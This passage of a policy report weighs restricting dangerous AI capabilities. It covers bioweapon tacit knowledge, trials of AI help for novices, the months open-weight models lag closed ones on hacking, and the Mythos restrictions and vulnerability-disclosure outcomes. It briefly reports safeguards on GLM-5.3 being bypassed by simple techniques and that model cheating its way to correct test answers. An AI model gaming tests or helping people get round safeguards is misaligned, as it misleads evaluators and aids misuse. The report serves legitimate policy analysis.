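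Late review can therefore still limit how many people learn to make something, but it does nothing about the laboratory that already has it. AI developers are often in the same position as the Australian scientists, because they learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training. Restricting public access at that stage may reduce misuse by outsiders, but it is too late to prevent risks inside the company, where staff may already be using the model, as Anthropic's were with Mythos Preview.

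### Hands-on skill

Withholding a paper prevents harm only if somebody could have used it, and a written method leaves out much of what an experienced biologist knows. This tacit knowledge, as researchers call it, includes steady technique, recognising when cells look unhealthy, and guessing why an experiment has failed. People mostly learn it by practice or from someone working beside them.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, made the fullest case for this barrier in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She found that even the Soviet programme, with its large budgets and complete documents, had to send experienced staff when it moved production to a new site. Secrecy added to the problem because it kept scientists from talking freely and passing on what they had learned. On her account, a terrorist group would face the same problem with fewer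 people and less time.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example. It had money, several years and members with scientific training, and it tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax. GBH's *Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2014) mentions that the cult's botulinum attacks in the 1990s failed. The former US navy secretary Richard Danzig and his colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members, attributed much of the failure to a lack of practical know-how. They weren't wholly reassured, because the cult kept trying after its failures and managed to make the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

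If lack of skill is the main obstacle to misuse, publishing a dangerous result adds little risk from people who have never worked in a laboratory. It adds more risk from trained biologists, though some of them could have reached the result unaided. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that security experts rely too much on this obstacle, because the simplest forms of misuse may need only basic laboratory skills, which students can learn in an ordinary degree course.

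### What AI adds for a novice

An AI model may supply part of what a paper leaves out. It can answer questions during an experiment and use a photograph to suggest what went wrong. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. But a novice also has to know what to ask, recognise bad advice and carry out the suggested steps correctly.

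*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this, held in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that need the same kinds of skill as making a virus. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the misuse filters switched off. The others had the internet without AI.

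Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with one of the easier tasks, in which 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, but this difference could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical work.

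So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for about 40% to succeed with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from those models is therefore unlikely for users like these, but the effect could be anything from a small hindrance to a substantial advantage.

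The trial first appeared to support the idea that practical skill was the bottleneck. At one difficult stage, records indicated that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials, but only 12 succeeded. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the participants' notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that only 29 had started the hands-on work with a plan that could have succeeded. Twelve out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

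The models' wrong advice was part of the problem, and models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41% may be an overestimate, since the people who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest. But it suggests that some of the barrier in 2025 was poor AI advice, which developers have since improved, and that inexperience accounted for less of the barrier than the trial seemed to show.

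AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than novices did using them. In the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a difficult experiment. AISI also reports that novices in its studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, but it gives no figures, so readers cannot compare that result with the Cambridge trial.

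Other laboratory studies are too small to settle the matter. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two. One, with eight people, found no evidence of a benefit. In the other, with ten, the AI group did somewhat better. The developer Reflection reported a trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) in which its Beam model gave novices no material help. That trial was also small and involved no laboratory work. It compared Beam with another AI model, Kimi K3, so it can't show how much either model adds to an internet search. Reflection was then only beginning laboratory trials of more capable models.

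These studies also provide little evidence about people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users who have studied basic university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. They also have fewer practical skills left to learn.

Machines may eventually do more of the practical work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and operate the equipment. People built and stocked the laboratory and fixed some breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, and did not show that a novice could do dangerous work there. But the person making the request needs less skill than before.

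AI changes the value of withholding a paper in two opposite ways. If AI lowers the skill needed to misuse a dangerous paper, more people could do so, and withholding it prevents more harm. But AI may also help readers work out the missing details. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only part of how they built them, in some cases to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can reconstruct such tools from public information. Where they can, withholding details delays misuse only for as long as the agents take to work them out.

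## How long restricted AI capabilities stay out of public reach

In the worked example, the value of withholding a model depended on how soon the public got an equal one from someone else. Researchers have measured this delay for hacking skills, mostly by tracking open-weight models, and recent estimates range from about four to seven months. Closed models that anyone can use through a developer's service have caught up faster.

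### How researchers measure the lag

The basic way to measure how far an open-weight model trails closed ones is to test it, find the closed model that scored about the same, and count the months between their release dates. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on this index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, so K2.6 was about five months behind. But K2.6's score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, a range that includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6.

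Averaging over many models gives a steadier estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months on Epoch AI's index since January 2026, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used two kinds of test to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. The first was 70 short tasks, some suitable for a technically minded novice and some for an expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. In the second test, models attacked "The Last Ones", a simulated company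 network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than tasks. Through most of 2025, it had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, but it rated the model's general ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

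Another approach measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. According to 4o4 AI, AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* used 291 tasks, with time estimates that ten security professionals helped calibrate. It measured the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. For models released since 2024, that length has doubled about every 5.7 months. The study puts GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind the best closed models, so GLM-5 could handle tasks roughly half as long as they could.

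Two measurements are more recent. Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a separate Epoch AI index of cyber skills and found that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, was at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's latest model, had matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June with restricted access, on three new simulated networks. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service four and a half months after Mythos 5's release and published the weights about two weeks later.

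| Measured by | What the tests covered | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General capability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
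| AgentLab | Cyber tasks timed by experts | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Attacks on simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

### Why the figures differ

These results don't settle whether hacking skills spread more slowly than general ability. Epoch AI's two figures suggest they do, while CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite. Each group chose its own tests, and a model can be strong at one skill and weak at another.

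The lag also varies over time, shrinking on the day a strong open-weight model comes out and then growing until the next one. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on 23 October, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, three points behind the best closed model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). Edwards and Emberson averaged over these changes, whereas the cyber measurements mostly compare particular models.

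Closed models also improve unevenly. AISI's July study found GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill AISI had seen. AISI warned that the result could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would make the same jump.

All these measurements count from the date a developer announces or releases a closed model. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks by then, so a developer's staff can have access to a capability for longer than the published lag.

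A restricted capability comes within public reach when a comparable open-weight model is released, although the largest of these models need expensive computers. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). A capability may also be much cheaper to use by the time an open-weight model has it. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost at $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later.

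Test scores can be too low or too high. AISI probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them. But the simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, which may have made them easier to attack than defended ones. Cheating may also have inflated some scores. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 had reached some correct answers this way.

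### Biology

No comparable estimate of the lag seems to exist for biology, and AISI says that nobody should infer one from its cyber results. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on biology, but it measured the model's safeguards, which blocked fewer sensitive questions than those of US models.

It is hard to decide which score would matter. The 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* points out that no public test could rule out that the models then available would substantially help amateurs. The Cambridge laboratory trial has since found that models of that generation gave novices no clear benefit. An open-weight model could therefore match a closed one on every written test without anyone knowing whether it had made a new kind of harm possible.

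The essay guesses that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly by raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by slightly more than 0.1% a year. Each month their release is delayed would therefore save about 8,000 lives in expectation. This estimate assumes that safeguards on closed models work, and it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are. Even so, the essay advises people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against such releases. It argues that open weights help outside researchers study how to control more powerful AI, and that this probably outweighs the deaths.

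### How a restriction loses its effect

Rivals can develop a restricted capability independently. In August 2019, for example, two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full GPT-2 model, six months after OpenAI had announced it and about three months before OpenAI released it. There are more rivals now. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that produce highly capable models and release them with open weights. A restriction loses most of its effect once any one of them matches the restricted model, so the lag depends on the fastest developer.

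A rival can save some of the work of building a model through distillation, in which it sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, US officials allege that Chinese developers have distilled American models, which would have let them build comparable systems more cheaply. OpenAI and Anthropic stand to gain commercially from limits on open-weight competitors. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't show how many months distillation saves.

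Both routes are easier when the public has the model. A distiller can buy answers from a public service, but needs someone with access to pass on answers from a withheld model. Engineers at a rival company can also use a public model to write code or as a benchmark for their own model. Withholding a model may therefore lengthen the lag. In the worked example, a lag of seven months instead of five lowers the expected total by about 0.6 percentage points if defences improve whether or not the public has the model. Safeguards on a public service such as Fable 5 offer part of the same protection, because the skills they block are harder for a distiller to copy than the model's general skills.

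Withholding a model has less effect on a rival that trains its own through practice, because that method does not require another company's model. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by having it work on security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Rivals also learned from Anthropic's April announcement that a model like Mythos Preview was possible.

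People can also get more out of a weaker model by improving the software around it or letting it work for longer. In the study of expert-timed tasks, researchers reran OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on the tasks it had failed, letting it process up to 10 million tokens (short pieces of text) on each. The length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At the rate of progress the study found, that gain equals about ten months of model improvement, which is longer than any lag in the table. The best closed models would presumably also gain from more tokens, but restricting access to them doesn't stop people from using more tokens with models they already have.

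Security companies build software for this purpose. One of them, Aisle, said in June that its system outperformed Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Aisle sells the system, so its claim is weak evidence by itself.

Theft of a model's weights could end a restriction without any further training. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA language model, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online. A theft would be harder to notice if the thief kept the weights secret, and measurements of public models would not show it. Unauthorised use of a hosted model is easier to contain. The group that got into Mythos through a vendor could use the model only until Anthropic cut off its access, unless the group had saved enough answers to train another model.

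### When other models matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Within weeks, the public could use a model with similar capabilities, behind safeguards. An open-weight model with similar capabilities became available after about five to seven months.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Public access | Comparison | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | Hosted, with safeguards | A jump in cyber skill that AISI grouped with Mythos Preview's | 16 days |
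| 9 June | Fable 5 | Hosted, with safeguards | Same underlying model as Mythos 5 | 9 weeks |
| Late July | Kimi K3 | Open weights | Completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts | Under 4 months |
| Late August | GLM-5.3 | Open weights | Close to Mythos Preview at building working attacks | Under 5 months |
| Early November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open weights | Level with Mythos 5 on three simulated networks | About 7 months |

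Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the cyber test "The Last Ones", in April. By July, four publicly released closed models had also completed it, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers had switched off the safeguards on the US models, which an ordinary user would have had to get around. The results therefore show when the public got access to the models more reliably than when it got access to all their capabilities.

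Kimi K3 was much less reliable. It completed all 32 steps of the network in one of its ten attempts but averaged only 17, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5. On another test, of 41 flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, those models gained full control of the target 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, came closer. Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and held back the weights for two weeks. It then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's approach, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too.

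In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building working attacks (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, 2026). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never worked on the Claude models with safeguards.

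Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Barry's estimate is more cautious. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both results could be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building attacks on single programs but weaker at other cyber skills.

In AISI's December tests, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small network with ordinary defences in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for Claude Mythos 5 (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). Kimi refused none of the tasks. With so few attempts, AISI could not rule out a modest difference between the two models. AISI also did not test Kimi's ability to write attacks on particular flaws, which Moonshot says it deliberately reduced before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A developer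 can apparently withhold one skill while releasing the rest of a model, though others may be able to restore that skill through further training.

In June, Anthropic estimated that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The first open-weight one, GLM-5.3, arrived less than three months later, and it was enough to end most of the protection implied by the forecast. Counting from February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, it took about six months.

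A lag of five to seven months is no longer than the lags for models that were public from the start, so withholding Mythos Preview did not visibly slow the open-weight developers. But this is a poor test of whether withholding can slow them, because GPT-5.5 was on sale from 23 April and anyone who wanted a strong model to learn from could use it. The leading developers would probably all have to withhold their models together to lengthen the lag.

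The end of the lag didn't bring immediate disaster. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little public evidence of change more than a month after the GLM-5.3 weights came out. He argued that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing attacks without creating a new level of danger. A run of serious software flaws and reported break-ins followed. At the end of October, Lambert largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) but admitted he was nervous about it. Two months is a short time to judge by, since it takes time for attackers to turn a flaw into a successful crime and for victims to notice.

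Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into AISI's hardest network, which has no known weakness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into it in every run they completed. AISI expects open-weight models to reach that level of skill during 2027.

### The June 2026 suspension

A second test began with a US government order on 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed off until 1 July. Restoring the less safeguarded model first makes more sense if officials worried mainly about unvetted users than if they worried about the model itself. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new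 GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers and said that this should not become the normal process.

The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, but GPT-5.5 remained available. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, and foreign users could download them without permission. CAISI later found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest US models, so it was only a partial substitute. By 23 June OpenAI had also made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, and that model outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. The US government has less influence over open-weight releases. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's new voluntary reviews have not covered them so far.

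The suspension therefore removed one of several options for less than three weeks. It may have removed very little if Anthropic was right that weaker models could reproduce the behaviour described in the Amazon report that led to the order. Before the suspension ended, Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the suspension.

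However, Anthropic's comparison covered only the behaviour in Amazon's report. The Chrome test in July showed that the strongest closed models could do things that the best open-weight model at the time could not. If people had been bypassing Fable 5's safeguards to do that kind of work, a suspension could have denied them a capability that they could not download until late August.

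## What defenders did with the time restrictions bought

Defenders had just under five months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the first comparable open-weight model. They used the time to find far more software flaws than anyone could repair. Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing and publishes how many flaws in open-source software have reached each stage of repair, so outsiders can see at least part of what the delay achieved.

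### What the partners found

Glasswing partners used the model largely on their own software. Anthropic says that by 22 May about 50 of them had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much the restricted model added to the tools people already had.

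In October Anthropic said that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But partners with the most flaws to report may have been the most likely to answer, so that estimate may be too high. The figure also counts flaws when they are found, and attackers can still use them until someone fixes them. Two days later Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

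### From a finding to a repair

Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, including some that only the model had rated, and the maintainers had fixed 75.

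Anthropic's latest published totals cover flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the matching totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models flagged | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
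| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reports fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, maintainers fixed about 23 flaws a week, while the number of reports grew by about 149 a week. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the November queue, even if no new reports arrived.

The long queue is less alarming than it looks, because maintainers fix the worst flaws first. By May they had fixed 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported and 2% of the others. Anthropic may also have missed some fixes, since maintainers do not always announce them.

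Many of the reports are also about minor problems. In early November the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, received 45 reports from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends findings without human review. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that 41 of them identified real problems. That 91% rate is close to the 94% that outside firms confirm in Anthropic's main programme. But the maintainers, who had recently tightened their criteria, accepted only five as security flaws, all of low severity. The model itself had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. Thirteen days after the reports arrived, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

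*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It counts 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in the year to early November. Attackers are known to have used only two. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but attackers would also have used few of the flaws if they had been fixed early. Garrity found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed public record, while its summary gives a total of 629, so the true number of fixes is uncertain.

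Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The jump in duplicates from 2 in September to 1,670 in November therefore reflects Anthropic's record-keeping more than the work of rivals or attackers. It doesn't support Garrity's further claim that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

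### The slowest step

Anthropic blames the slow pace mainly on the human work of checking what the models find. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company has been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 after review. Some of the rest were already known, and others were waiting because nobody had time to report them.

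But Anthropic had sent another 3,225 reports without outside review, and maintainers had still fixed only about an eighth of all the reports they received. Some had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down. Checking reports faster would therefore mostly lengthen the maintainers' queue. The slowest step for open-source software is the repair, because a maintainer has to change the code without breaking anything that relies on it. Anthropic's models often suggest a patch, and Stenberg found a few of these almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix.

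Companies that repair their own code fix flaws much faster, partly because they do not have to wait for an outside volunteer. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Opus 4.7 was generally available, so these repairs did not depend on access to Mythos.

A patch protects only those who install it. It can even increase the danger for those who delay, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. According to figures cited by Aspen Digital, part of a US think tank, organisations take a median of 43 days to fully resolve flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers already use, up from 32, while the average time between the announcement of a flaw and its first use in an attack is less than a day. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how long organisations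 remain exposed. The delay also varies widely by product. Firefox normally updates itself, while a hospital may have to take a scanner out of service and wait for its manufacturer to approve the change.

On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the time maintainers get before Anthropic publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The geneticist Paul Keim wanted the same kind of fixed expiry date for secret biological data. The shorter limit makes sense if attackers with similar models will soon find the same flaws. But it doesn't give volunteer maintainers more hours to repair them, and publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers who had not found it.

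### Who went without

Starting with the largest software companies was sensible, because one repair to a common operating system can protect everyone who installs it. But Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* argued in April that this left out medical devices, industrial controls and the software of regional banks. Mythos was probably weaker on such software because its training data included less of it. An attacker who knew the field could make up for that weakness, but Anthropic's engineers lacked the specialised knowledge to check such systems.

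In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, so Glasswing's roughly 200 members were at most 0.1% of that group.

A hospital outside the programme still benefits if the company that makes its records software is a partner and the hospital installs the fixes. If the company isn't a partner, giving the hospital a model may not help much, because a hospital can rarely change its supplier's code. The hospital could still use the model to look for badly configured systems and signs of a break-in.

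Local authorities depend more on government help. A US executive order of 2 June directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to make it easier for state and local bodies and infrastructure operators to get security tools. Aspen Digital recommended that CISA do this through new advisory councils, which did not yet have members. Defenders abroad can also lose access overnight because of a US order, as they did on 12 June.

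Small open-source projects are mostly short of people. Seven technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million in March to help maintainers handle the large number of reports, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic donated $4 million in April and promised $35 million in August, but the August pledge was in credits for using its models. Credits can help a group that writes patches for others, but they do not pay volunteers for the time they spend reading long reports.

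Anthropic's OSS Scanner service won't reach the most overloaded projects. *OSS Scanner* describes it as meant for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. Sending unreviewed findings to overloaded projects would probably do harm, but leaving them out means that the projects furthest behind benefit least from faster discovery.

### How widely to share the tools

Aspen Digital argues for giving many more defenders AI tools soon. Attackers can download open-weight models that are only months behind the restricted ones, so restrictions mainly affect people who follow the rules. Defenders also have advantages that attackers lack, including lawful access to their own systems, more computing power and far more people. But they can use these advantages only if they have the tools and know how to work with them. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in in July, closed models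 refused to help.

The main argument for keeping access narrow is that every approved organisation adds insiders and gives outsiders another way in, as when one group reached Mythos through a vendor. In May Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough for a general release. More users would also find more flaws, and many of their reports would go to the same few maintainers.

Aspen Digital partly accepts this last point. It warns that a programme that hands out models without people to check the results "delivers noise without signal", and it wants CISA to supply training and worked examples along with the tools. That is better than access alone, but it still would not give maintainers the hours they need. The misuse argument for restricting access is strongest while no open-weight model can do the same things as the closed one. Once one can, denying defenders the closed model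 prevents little misuse, unless that model is still clearly better.

Anthropic has tried two options between wide and narrow access. One, introduced in August, gives customers the results of Mythos 5's work without direct use of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer might receive a list of suggested patches but could not ask the model to write an attack. This could help hospitals and utilities that already buy security products but have no experts of their own. But a description of a flaw is also useful to attackers, so the plan works only if customers scan software they are responsible for.

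In October Anthropic set up three levels of trusted access. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) presents them as a way to match access to a team's work. The lowest level is for tasks such as investigating break-ins and analysing flaws, and the middle one adds authorised test attacks. The highest has the fewest safeguards and is for a limited set of organisations, including the existing Glasswing members.

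Anthropic tested the levels by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the same 50 hacking tasks under each set of rules. The safeguards blocked all 50 for an ordinary user and 46 for a user at the lowest level. At the middle level they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. From that level up, safety therefore depends largely on whether Anthropic has approved the right people and whether they keep their accounts secure. The results do not show how often the lowest level blocks legitimate defensive work, which matters just as much to its intended users.

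### Why biological defences take longer

A software patch costs almost nothing to copy, and a company can often test it in hours and withdraw it if it fails. A vaccine has to be shown to be safe in healthy people, and the trials can only go so fast because researchers must wait to see who falls ill. Factories then have to make millions of doses to the same standard, and health workers have to give them one person at a time.

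Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, the first volunteer received an experimental dose in March, and in December regulators authorised the first vaccine with results from large trials. Researchers managed this only because they had spent years working on related viruses and on the vaccine technology.

| Defence | Time to make it | Time to reach people |
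|---|---|---|
| Repair of a serious open-source flaw | About two weeks, for flaws that maintainers fixed | A median of 43 days to resolve flaws already in use by attackers |
| Covid-19 test | Days to design | Weeks or months to reach enough laboratories |
| Covid-19 vaccine | 11 months | About another year to reach half the world's people |
| Stockpile of masks | Months or years, depending on factories | Days or weeks, if the stock is still there |

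A diagnostic test is the biological defense most like a software patch. Scientists designed one for Covid-19 within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but faulty early test kits set US laboratories back several weeks. Stockpiles are quick to use, but governments have to keep paying for them. The United States gave out much of its mask reserve during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of those masks by 2020.

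Biological defenses, like software patches, can be developed but not deployed. When mpox spread in 2022, the US government already owned enough bulk vaccine for millions of doses, but most of it was not yet in vials.

Five months is therefore too short to protect a population with a new vaccine. It could be long enough to try existing drugs against a new threat, as the botulinum toxin case showed once the right laboratory had the bacterium. Officials could also design a test and send it to local laboratories, update the lists that DNA companies use to screen orders, or buy masks if factories have some to spare. Masks and cleaner air are especially useful because they work against many airborne germs, so nobody needs to know which one an attacker would choose.

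An AI model could speed up some of this by suggesting vaccine designs or promising drugs, but it would not shorten the wait for trial results or build a factory. OpenAI has a programme for this field, Rosalind Biodefense. The number of approved users will be a poor measure of its value, and a better one is whether a test, drug or vaccine becomes ready sooner.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that Kevin Esvelt co-founded, wants governments to prepare before a model reaches a dangerous level in biology. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes giving independent testers proper access to new models and giving some legal protection to developers who act on the results. It also proposes standard tests that would make models' scores comparable. Under its third proposal, developers would by default withhold advanced biological abilities from users whose identity they had not checked.

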